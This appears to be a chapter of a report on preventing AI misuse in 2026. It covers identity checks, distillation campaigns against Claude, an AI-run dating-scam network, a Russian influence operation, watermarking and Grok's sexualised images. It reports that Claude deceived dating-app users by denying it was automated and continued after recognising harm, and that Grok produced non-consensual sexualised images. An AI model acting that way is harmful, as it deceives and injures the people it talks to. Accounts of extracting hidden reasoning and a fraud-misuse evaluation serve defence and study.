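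Neither company cites a law that requires it to identify every customer. Anthropic mentions "legal obligations" without specifying them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers, but it covered rented computing, not access to a finished model. Other laws can indirectly make checks necessary, as the June export controls did when they made access to Claude Fable 5 depend on nationality.

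Checks triggered by suspicion affect far fewer people than universal ones. In the earlier hypothetical, a provider that asked only flagged users for identification would spare 99.9% of its customers, and the honest users it had flagged could keep their accounts. If someone had stolen the key, the request could also alert the real owner. In that case, asking the owner to confirm recent activity would be more useful than asking for a passport.

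An identity document does not show what someone intends to do, and a determined offender may be able to get past the check. Anthropic found that the criminal group GTG-50020 had automated parts of the process of passing identity checks at financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and stockpiled the verified accounts for later use. These checks make each new account more expensive for such a group, but they are a bigger obstacle to someone working alone.

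Some users object to identity verification on privacy grounds. Anthropic's contractor, Persona, collects and holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy them or use them to train models. Persona also performs age checks for ChatGPT and the games platform Roblox, so a single breach could expose customers of several companies. Those customers could not change their faces the way a company can replace a leaked key in minutes. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about identity data being concentrated with vendors. It also reports that Wisconsin's governor vetoed an age-verification bill in April 2026 because of similar privacy risks.

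Honest customers can also lose access. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one customer refused to provide an ID for fear of a leak, and others reported that the identity check kept failing. One had used OpenAI's services since the beginning but could not get the newest tools. People who pass without trouble rarely post about it, so the thread can't be used to estimate the failure rate. But OpenAI's rules do leave some people with little recourse. The company accepts identity documents only from supported countries and territories, rejects digital IDs, and will not manually override a result or explain it in detail. Customers who can't pass may keep access to older models, but that access becomes less useful as OpenAI retires them.

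## Copying a model through its answers

Some buyers of resold access use it for illicit distillation, which means training a rival model on the answers. The provider can reduce the reward for this directly, by making answers worse for training while keeping them useful to read, because the offender wants the answers themselves and the provider controls what they contain. In most other misuse, the reward is something the provider doesn't control, such as a ransom payment or a stolen database.

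### How one model learns from another

A stronger model, the teacher, answers a large set of questions. The developer then trains a weaker model, the student, to produce the same answers. Toner's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* traces the method to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. In that version, the student copied the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher rated a picture 90% likely to show a dog and 9% likely to show a wolf, the student also learned that dogs look like wolves, which it could not learn from the word "dog" alone.

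An API usually returns only text, so anyone copying a model from outside has to train on the text. The student predicts each token of the teacher's answer from the question and the tokens before it, and training makes the teacher's choice more likely next time. Formally, training minimises

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the question, yₜ is token number t of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student gives to that token.

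Written-out reasoning is especially useful for copying a model. Many current models work through a hard problem in a long passage, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A student model trained only on the answer to a mathematics problem, say 17, may learn little more than how to guess, while one trained on the trace can learn each step that leads to the answer. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on defences against copying, notes that student models trained on traces have matched and sometimes surpassed the models they copied, at a fraction of the cost.

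Nobody can copy a whole model from its answers. That would require the file of its parameters, which Toner estimates at several terabytes for today's leading models. A developer can use the answers to speed up or skip some stages of training, but still needs a model to train, computer chips and skilled staff.

Much distillation is legitimate. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions. Academics often distil commercial models for research, and Toner reports that most people in the field accept this as long as the result doesn't compete with the original.

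### The campaigns Anthropic attributed

Anthropic first named companies in February 2026, when its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to TechInformed.

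In its September report, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them. Anthropic made the attributions itself and has high confidence in them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
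| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover different lengths of time, so they don't rank the campaigns by intensity. DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times Moonshot's.

Alibaba collected reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to train its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training. Xiaomi saved its users' conversations and later ran them through Claude. SenseTime bought transcripts of exchanges with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a reseller under a shell company, apparently to record what its customers asked and received.

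These methods had victims besides Anthropic. People who thought they were using a Chinese model had their names, email addresses and company data sent to an American competitor. One DeepSeek customer exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

The figures for the Alibaba campaign cast doubt on how well Anthropic contained it. In a June 10 letter to two US senators, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. If the September total of 151 million covers the same campaign, the count grew by at least 122 million after June 5, when Anthropic already knew about the campaign. Some of that increase may be older traffic that Anthropic missed at first, in which case the campaign grew less than the totals suggest.

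Outsiders can't check the attributions, because the evidence is in Anthropic's private logs. Some of it sounds strong. TechInformed reports that Anthropic linked the February campaign to Moonshot partly because details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But the companies share resellers. Some accounts in Alibaba's pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so assigning each exchange to the right company must involve some judgement.

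Other American companies describe the same problem. In a February memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract its models' abilities, according to House testimony by Mahmood. Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. That is much smaller than Anthropic's totals, but the figures aren't comparable because Google's covers one campaign and each of Anthropic's covers everything it attributes to a company over three months.

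Three of the accused companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, did not immediately respond to Reuters in February, according to Babu in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. Alibaba, also accused, did not immediately respond in June. In September, China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to Chan (2026) in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

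### Why limits on each account don't work

Distillers get round limits on the number of requests per account, a form of target hardening (technique 1), by using more accounts.

At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 per account per day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. A programmer with an AI agent could send that many on a busy day, but wouldn't keep going through every night. Moonshot spread its requests much more thinly, relaying almost 300,000 through 5,380 accounts over ten days. That is an average of fewer than six per account per day, so each account would have looked like that of an occasional user.

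The number of accounts a distiller needs is its daily requests divided by the daily limit per account. With a limit of 100, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts at its peak. The same limit would not have affected Moonshot. Even to make Moonshot double its accounts, Anthropic would have had to allow fewer than three requests a day per account, which would have made the service useless to almost everyone.

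A large campaign, then, can get around a limit by paying for more accounts. If an account cost $20 a month, Alibaba's extra 26,500 accounts would cost $530,000 a month. A company that trains frontier models could probably afford that, and resellers who open accounts with stolen cards pay less.

Looking at accounts together is more promising than looking at them individually. Alibaba's software added the same text to every request, and thousands of unrelated users are unlikely to do that by chance. Anthropic looks for shared patterns in request metadata, tries to trace the accounts to one organisation, and then acts against all of them. This is formal surveillance (technique 10), applied to a group of accounts instead of a single user.

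Distillers can respond by splitting the group between companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes campaigns that run through providers' own APIs, cloud platforms and third-party services that hide who the user is. When one route closes, the software switches to another. No single company sees the whole campaign, so the agencies recommend that companies compare records. They also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

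Blocking most of a campaign's requests may still not be enough to prevent copying. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Even if Anthropic had blocked 99% of Alibaba's requests, about 1.5 million would have got through.

### Making each answer worth less

The alternative is to reduce what a distiller gains from each answer. Anthropic's main measure is to show a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. This conceals the target (technique 11), much as an unmarked truck conceals bullion. It also denies benefits (technique 15), because a student model trained on the summary misses many of the steps. Users who only want the answer lose much less than distillers do.

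Withholding the trace creates a technical problem, because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, and the customer's software normally sends back everything that has happened so far. Anthropic therefore encrypts the reasoning so the customer cannot read it, and gives the software a coded reference to it. The software returns the reference with the next request, and Anthropic's servers look up the original.

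Distillers have still persuaded Claude to reveal some of its reasoning. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek also found a way around the coded references. Anthropic has since revised its protections and says it is introducing more.

With Claude Fable 5.1, new API accounts can no longer change the instructions, tools or messages that came before Claude's reasoning in a conversation, because distillers often edited them to make Claude disclose that reasoning. This hardens the target, but it may inconvenience honest developers who shorten old messages to save money. The restriction covers only new accounts, so someone with a stolen key to an older account may still be able to make these edits.

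Anthropic also trains classifiers to recognise extraction attempts. When it is confident that requests belong to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. There is some evidence that similar safeguards can disrupt a campaign. Zhipu wanted to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up after the model's cybersecurity safeguards degraded the results. It then turned to models it considered less well protected.

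The three agencies advise companies to go further and "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers so as to "attenuate the payoffs". This is technique 15, though the agencies don't call it that. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests ways to rewrite reasoning so that student models learn badly from it. The rewriting harmed stronger students more, apparently because they learned the corrupted patterns more effectively. This helps a provider because its most serious rivals have the strongest students.

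A distiller who notices the alteration can discard the altered answers, and the agencies report that Chinese companies already test the quality of what they collect. *Hiding in Plain Sight* shows examples of earlier methods that visibly damaged the reasoning, and it tries to make the alteration harder to detect.

Secret alterations are also riskier for honest customers than a refusal. In a shop, the cashier removes the ink tag when a customer pays, but a customer whom the provider wrongly suspects of distillation would not know that the provider had altered anything. In the earlier hypothetical about rare offenders, 99% of flagged users were honest. A detector that looks at groups of accounts should do better than that, but even a few subtly wrong answers could do serious damage in a hospital or an engineering firm. Altering only the reasoning would be safer than altering the answer, provided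 that nobody relies on the reasoning.

The rewriting method can also leave a watermark, a hidden pattern that a student model picks up in training. The owner can then test a suspected copy for the pattern by asking it questions. This identifies property (technique 13), as branding does for cattle. In the researchers' tests, detection took only a few questions and produced almost no false alarms. A watermark would be useful when the accused company denies copying, but it might not survive if the distiller rewrites the material before training on it. Zhipu has already run captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it up.

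### What users lose

Hiding a model's reasoning to prevent copying also hides it from honest users. A programmer who can read the reasoning may spot the false assumption behind faulty code, and a student can see where a proof went wrong. *Hiding in Plain Sight* warns that summaries of the reasoning can omit important logical steps or add claims that the original did not contain, which makes users trust the model less.

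Researchers outside the company lose more when they can see only a summary of a model's reasoning. Some of them read the full traces to find out whether a model is cheating on a task or has recognised that it is being tested. With a summary, they depend on the provider's account of that reasoning, and the provider has a commercial interest in how the account looks. Providers could let approved researchers read the full traces under a contract, as they already let security professionals use restricted capabilities, though this too would probably favour large institutions.

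Toner points out that many measures against distillation will also flag legitimate work and hinder normal commercial use. A company that tests a model on 50,000 questions before buying it may look a lot like a distiller.

### How much the copying explains

Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends partly on how much distillation helps the Chinese companies. The agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Toner told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason the companies had kept up, and that Chinese researchers were innovative.

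The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is good evidence that the companies value the material, but it doesn't measure how much their models improved. Some of the advisory's details are also hard to accept. It says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, though OpenAI lets anyone download that model.

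In July, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3, according to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reported that Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that the company must have set a world record by building a frontier model in 15 days. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also pointed to a lack of evidence.

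Xia's joke works only against the claim that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable. A company with a nearly finished model could use two or three weeks of answers for a last round of training. Fable had also been public for three days in June before Anthropic suspended it. In September the agencies repeated the accusation as fact, without publishing the evidence. Anthropic's description of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus but not Fable.

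### Misuse, breach of contract or competition

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treat the campaigns as a breach of their terms of service, because their purpose was to train competing models. Toner calls this "a contractual violation". She adds that recreating a competitor's training data might also count as improperly acquiring a trade secret, though lawyers have yet to settle the question.

Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation covers large, secret and unauthorised campaigns, and the company says fraud usually makes them possible. The fraud and the copying are separate wrongs. Using a stolen credit card is a crime whatever the thief does with the answers. A company that paid for its accounts under its own name and then trained a rival model would have broken a contract, but the provider would have no false identity to detect. The agencies describe a case in between, in which Chinese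 companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

China's commerce ministry considers distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and calls the US accusations a double standard, the state-run Global Times reported (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In the same newspaper, Tian Feng accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of distillation.

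The charge of double standards has some force. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had itself agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over the use of their books. An author whose book was used without permission to train Claude might see little difference between that and what Alibaba did. But this argument is about whether Anthropic deserves sympathy, and it doesn't excuse using stolen cards or sending customers' private data to another company without telling them.

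Anthropic also presents distillation as a safety problem, because Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. In its research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contained little about either subject. This gives the public a reason to care about what could otherwise be a commercial dispute. The danger also depends on the company that trains the copy, which can add its own safeguards.

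### Government action in 2026

On April 23, Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The government planned to share intelligence with AI companies and help them build defences. Lawfare called this "a little governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would worry the Chinese companies. The September advisory was more detailed but only made recommendations.

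*Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) says that export controls were of little use at the time of the Alibaba letter because they did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. Just Security argues that technical defences have not been enough and proposes escalating penalties. The government could put the companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to them, and then impose financial sanctions.

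Such penalties might deter distillers better than they would deter most hackers. Alibaba and Xiaomi can't return under another name the way a banned user can, and they have foreign customers and suppliers to lose. A mistaken attribution would do far more damage than a mistaken ban, so the government would need stronger evidence than it has published. China's commerce ministry has promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies.

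## Scams and influence operations that pay off outside the API

Scammers and propagandists, unlike companies that copy a model, use the model's answers to get money or attention from other people. The model's provider controls neither of these rewards. In two operations exposed in 2026, app stores, payment firms and social platforms had more influence over the rewards than the AI companies did.

### A network of fake dating apps

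Anthropic describes an app studio in China, which it calls GTG-15001, that ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but Claude played about three-quarters of the people whose profiles users saw. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages.

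Users got a limited number of matches and messages and bought more with in-app coins, so the studio made money by keeping conversations going. It told Claude never to admit to being automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through fixed stages. The studio's software also generated fake likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

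The studio paid real people per task to do what Claude couldn't, such as making live video calls and following users back on social media. It mixed their profiles in with the artificial ones. Another company's model suggested three replies for them to choose from, and an image model produced profile pictures.

The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, whose users know the character is artificial. No single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but carried on, including when users mentioned serious illness or acute distress. Better training might have helped in those few cases, but not in the rest.

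Anthropic banned the accounts, most of which belonged to Chinese reseller networks, and shared its findings with Apple, Google and other AI companies. It did not say how much money the studio had made or whether the apps had shut down.

### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 25, 2026) describes the second operation. The operators, banned ChatGPT users who were very likely in Russia, used VPNs to hide their location. They promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. They wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, asked mostly for English comments with no linguistic sign of their origin, and posted the results on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram.

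The operation used ChatGPT mainly for publicity. OpenAI's models did not generate the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute also listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of it.

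Few people saw the typical post, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of category three on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads.

OpenAI also passed information to Meta, which removed seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the operators had spent around $6,400 on advertising, and about 200 accounts followed the Pages and about 200 followed the Instagram accounts. That is about $16 per follower, although the adverts may also have influenced people who didn't follow anything.

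Brandt found that the institute's website was still online and publishing after OpenAI announced the bans. OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

### How much refusals can prevent

A British study suggests that models' refusals to help with fraud have some effect. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), all at the AI Security Institute, worked with police and policy experts to test models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of a chief executive. They wrote sequences of 12 fixed prompts, with two for each stage from planning the fraud to expanding it. One version of each sequence stated the criminal purpose, while the other asked for the same information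 under a harmless pretext, such as preparing a security presentation.

The researchers tested 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Meta and xAI, including two downloadable models retrained to remove their safeguards. Another model gave each of the 20,088 results two grades from 1 (a refusal) to 6, one for how ready the material was to use and one for how far the information went beyond an ordinary web search.

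| Answers graded 4 or higher | All 14 models | The two without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Material ready to use in a fraud | 5.6% | 22.5% |
| Detailed guidance that is hard to find by searching | 7.5% | 10.7% |

The two models without safeguards produced usable material four times as often as the whole group, but the difference in information was much smaller. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safeguards, because Mai and colleagues did not test the same versions of them with safeguards intact. Both models were also fairly small, so a frontier model without safeguards might help a fraudster more.

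A harmless pretext raised the average grade by 0.86 points for usable material and 1.20 for information. Simple jailbreaks made no measurable difference, though the researchers did not try advanced ones. Even with the pretext, most models gave little more than general information.

The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may help fraudsters more. The study also measured only the advice and materials that models gave the fraudster. The dating studio needed staff more than advice, and Claude did the work of thousands of people by chatting with users. A provider can't refuse all requests for friendly conversation without shutting down honest companion apps.

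### Who can reduce the reward

App stores could have cut the dating studio off from customers by removing its apps, and from some of its income by withholding money they had not yet paid out. To guard against this, the studio made its apps show a special interface during store review and varied the names in their code so that automated checks would not link the apps to each other. The apps also had a built-in browser that could send payments to outside processors, and the studio could hide this feature from reviewers.

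An app store that takes a commission may also earn money from a fraudulent app until the store removes it. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* raised this problem for apps that undress people in photographs. Apple removed 15 apps and Google suspended many, but neither answered when asked what it did with the revenue. Refunding customers would deny the developer the benefit (technique 15) and remove the store's incentive to delay removing the app.

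Payment firms handle the money directly. A payment processor is better placed than a bank to notice a pattern of complaints and hold the money, because it sees thousands of customers paying the same business. A bank sees only one customer buying coins, which looks like any other small purchase. Banks have a better chance against the more familiar romance scam, in which a victim sends a large sum to a stranger, because they can delay the transfer and question the customer.

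Telephone companies matter most when scammers call or text their victims. The companies can block numbers that many people report, or flag calls that don't come from the number displayed. They could also make fake accounts harder to open, since some are registered with phone numbers. Meta describes another Russian influence network that registered accounts with numbers from the countries where its fake personas supposedly lived.

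Social platforms control much of the attention that influence operations want, and the adverts and profiles that scammers use to find victims. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that in 2025 Meta removed over 159 million scam adverts, 92% of them before anyone complained, and 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres. These figures don't measure how much scammers lost as a result.

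Removing accounts often only displaces the crime. In a joint operation with the US Justice Department and Thai police, Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts and other assets and shared intelligence that contributed to 63 arrests. But it saw signs that pressure on scam centres in Southeast Asia was pushing them into other countries. In Pakistan, it found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had probably stockpiled. An offender with a stockpile can replace a lost account cheaply. Withholding a payment costs the offender more, because by then they have already paid for the accounts, the staff and the AI.

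Each of these companies can act without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the messages, but none of them alone could have stopped the Burke Institute. Meta could remove the institute's Pages but not its Telegram channels, and only the company hosting the website could take it offline.

### What a provider can tell them

A provider can help by sharing indicators, which are details that let others recognise an operation, such as a web address or the name of an app's software package. Anthropic published several for the dating network. It privately gave Apple and Google the names of the app publishers and the methods used to evade review.

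Anthropic knew about the special review interface from the studio's developer documentation. A store reviewer sees only the finished app, which the studio had designed to look harmless during review. Similarly, OpenAI could see the same operators preparing posts for five platforms, while each platform saw only the posts on its own site.

Brandt argues that AI companies should publish threat reports as routinely as social media companies do, partly so that other firms can act on them. But operators can change a web address within hours of seeing it on a published list. Sharing the list privately avoids this, but then the public can't tell whether the recipient acted on it. Anthropic's account doesn't mention any warning to the payment processors, which could have blocked some of the payments.

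### Marking what a model produces

Technique 13 is identifying property, as farmers do when they brand cattle. The equivalent here is marking a text or image to show that a model produced it. If users could see that messages from a "human" match were marked, they would have less reason to buy coins.

New Claude models put an invisible watermark in their text using a version of SynthID-Text, an open-source method from Google DeepMind. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) explains that the watermark slightly influences the model's choices and adds no hidden characters. In a simplified version, a secret key and the last few words give each possible next word a score of 0 or 1. The model draws two candidates with its usual probabilities, and if only one scores 1, the software picks that one. Anyone with the key can later recalculate the scores,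 which average about 0.5 in ordinary text and more in marked text.

Detection needs a fairly long passage. The average over n tokens typically varies by about 0.5/√n by chance. For 200 tokens that is 0.035, so a marked text averaging 0.6 would stand out clearly. For 20 tokens it is 0.11, so the same average could easily be a coincidence.

The restricted choice of words also harms short texts more. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the drafters of the European code on marking set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, after discussions with major providers. Most dating messages and many social media posts are shorter than that.

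Light editing leaves most of the watermark in place, because changing a word affects only its own score and those of the next few words. But a propagandist can remove the watermark in seconds by translating the text or having another model rewrite it, since either replaces nearly all the words.

Finding the watermark doesn't prove that Claude wrote the text. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* notes that the watermark can also appear on human writing that Claude only edited or translated. Anthropic had not published a detection tool when it announced the scheme in August. The watermark also contains nothing that identifies the user, which protects the privacy of honest users but means that investigators can't use it to trace a person.

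For image files, Claude uses a signed provenance record, which states where the file came from. UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof* says that these records follow the C2PA standard and cover formats such as PNG and JPG. The software calculates a digital fingerprint of the file, then signs the fingerprint and the statement with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody alters the image, the fingerprint no longer matches.

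The record is easy to lose, however. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and some websites delete it when users upload pictures. The record can help an honest publisher prove where an image came from, but a missing record doesn't prove that someone stripped it out to deceive people, since many genuine photographs have no record either.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act made it a legal duty in 2026 to mark AI-generated content. FEDIL's *AI Act update*, Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026) and the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026) describe three main requirements.

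| Requirement | Who must meet it | Start date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | Providers of interactive systems | August 2 |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it | Providers of generative systems | August 2 for new systems, December 2 for older ones |
| Label deepfakes and published AI text on matters of public interest | Organisations that use the systems | August 2 |

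The December deadline ended the grace period for OpenAI and other companies whose tools were already in service before the summer, Loupia (2026) reported that day in *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text*, the duty to label text doesn't apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

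A voluntary code explains how providers can comply. Companies that sign it promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* notes that, except for signed records, there are not yet any requirements for making different companies' marks work together. A social platform may therefore need a separate detector for each company's watermark.

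Watermark coverage also varies by region. Anthropic marks the output of its new models worldwide, but *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had announced a watermark for text and code generated in the EU. If OpenAI goes by the user's apparent location, operators like those behind the Burke Institute could avoid the mark by using a VPN server outside the EU.

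The duty to disclose an AI fits the dating apps exactly, but their targets were in the United States, and a studio that lied to app stores would probably have ignored it. The studio ran the apps in which the messages appeared, so it would never have checked the messages for a watermark. Facebook or LinkedIn could check the Burke Institute's posts for one and label or remove them. OpenAI can supply the watermark and the warning, but only the platforms can stop the posts from reaching people.

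## Sexualised images of real people made with Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the Grok chatbot and owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account that users can ask to alter photographs. Around New Year 2026, Grok produced millions of sexualised pictures for these users, many showing real women who had not consented. xAI controlled the place where people saw the pictures, unlike the AI companies in the dating and propaganda operations.

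This misuse, which took one sentence and no skill, is a good test of Cornish and Clarke's last two columns, on provocations and excuses. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses it as its example of harm that a public model makes possible "out of the box". Many people asked for the images openly and apparently as a joke, which fits the mundane offender better than the predatory one. But the main estimates count images, not people, so a small group of enthusiasts could have made a large share of them.

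### How the practice spread

Users were already asking Grok to remove women's clothes in May 2025. In July, xAI launched an image generator, Grok Imagine. The company did not finish assessing the privacy risks until March 2026, according to MLT Aikins' *What the OPC’s Grok decision means for your organization*. By late December 2025, people were replying to women's photos with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly.

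On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between that day and January 8, about fourteen times the 311,762 from the previous nine days.

Three groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexualised. Conger and colleagues at the New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked some of the results by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used AI to help classify a random sample. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers a slightly earlier period.

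| Researchers | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000, December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| New York Times | 525,000, January 1 to 7 | Sexualised women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised men, women and children | 65%, or 3 million |

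The highest estimate may be too high. The Center counted images of people in swimwear and underwear as sexualised, and *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* notes that the Center did not analyse the requests, so it could not tell whether a photo was already revealing before Grok changed it.

The Center based its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children on 101 found in the sample. Given sampling error, the true figure could be roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and this range does not account for mistakes in judging age.

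### What each restriction achieved

xAI introduced its main restrictions in three steps.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What stayed open | Effect on volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 8–9 | Only paying subscribers could get images from Grok's X account | X's "Edit image" button, the Grok app and website | A significant fall, with no published figure |
| January 14 | The account stopped making images of real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers | The app and website | No published count |
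| By March 19 | Only subscribers could use the image generator on the app and website | Use by subscribers | No published count |

Conger and colleagues found that after the second step, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. xAI also blocked Grok from generating such images where they were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

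Nobody outside xAI can say how much of the activity moved to the app and website, because use there was private. Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women in June. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited findings that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

The first restriction required users to subscribe before they could generate images. A subscription costs money and leaves a payment record, so it adds effort and reduces anonymity (technique 8). Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* notes that benefit but also reports outrage that xAI was charging for abuse. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that users who asked for a picture got a reply saying they needed to subscribe. Grok could have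 said in the same reply that they needed the permission of the woman pictured.

### What regulators did

Governments that could block the service acted fastest. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia a day later and the Philippines on January 16. All three restored access within about three weeks, Malaysia after X added safeguards and the Philippines after xAI promised to remove certain tools.

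Formal investigations took much longer. Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, opened one on January 12 and called X's new measures "a welcome development" three days later. In October it began deciding whether X had broken the law. By then X had fixed a failure that let users see pornography without verifying their age, so Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints.

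In June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that X and xAI had violated privacy law by launching the image generator without proper safeguards, and recommended suspending it. Irish police had 244 investigations open by early March, about half concerning child sexual abuse material, so some users also faced a real risk of prosecution.

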